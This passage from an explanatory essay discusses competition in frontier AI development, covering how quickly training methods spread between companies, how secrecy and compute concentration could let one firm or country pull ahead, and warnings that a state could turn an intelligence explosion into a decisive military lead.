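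The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from China and were some months behind the leaders. They limit how far ordinary users and smaller companies can fall behind. They would do less to keep the race between developers close if growth became explosive, because a few months could then be a very large gap.

Methods have sometimes spread between developers within months. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. By January 2025, DeepSeek had released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and a description of the training. Sometimes a rumour is enough, as it was for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, because a rival that knows something is possible has a better idea of where to direct its computing power.

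Secrecy, however, makes it easier for one company to pull ahead, because the leading companies use their strongest models in research before they sell them. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace. If a company did that while a rival six months behind kept its old pace, the company would be 18 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. Outsiders might not notice until the company released something.

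Some evidence suggests that the hidden gap between the top companies is small. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Neither seems to have been far ahead in cryptography, though they might be less evenly matched in AI research.

Computing power is the factor that most clearly favours a small number of winners, because a competitor can copy a known training method quickly but needs years to build a data centre. In Ord's model, a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so it improves its software faster than an otherwise identical rival, and the difference compounds.

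The largest known differences are between countries. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The 7% figure compares only two sites, not the total computing power of China and America. SpaceX is not among the three leaders, so owning the biggest site does not guarantee the best model.

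These facts suggest that several companies will compete but that only one country may lead. If the US government took control of its leading developers, or persuaded them to pool their work, it could combine closely matched competitors into a single project with most of the best models and a large share of the chips. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. They add that rivals who saw this coming might attack first, or threaten to, while they still could.
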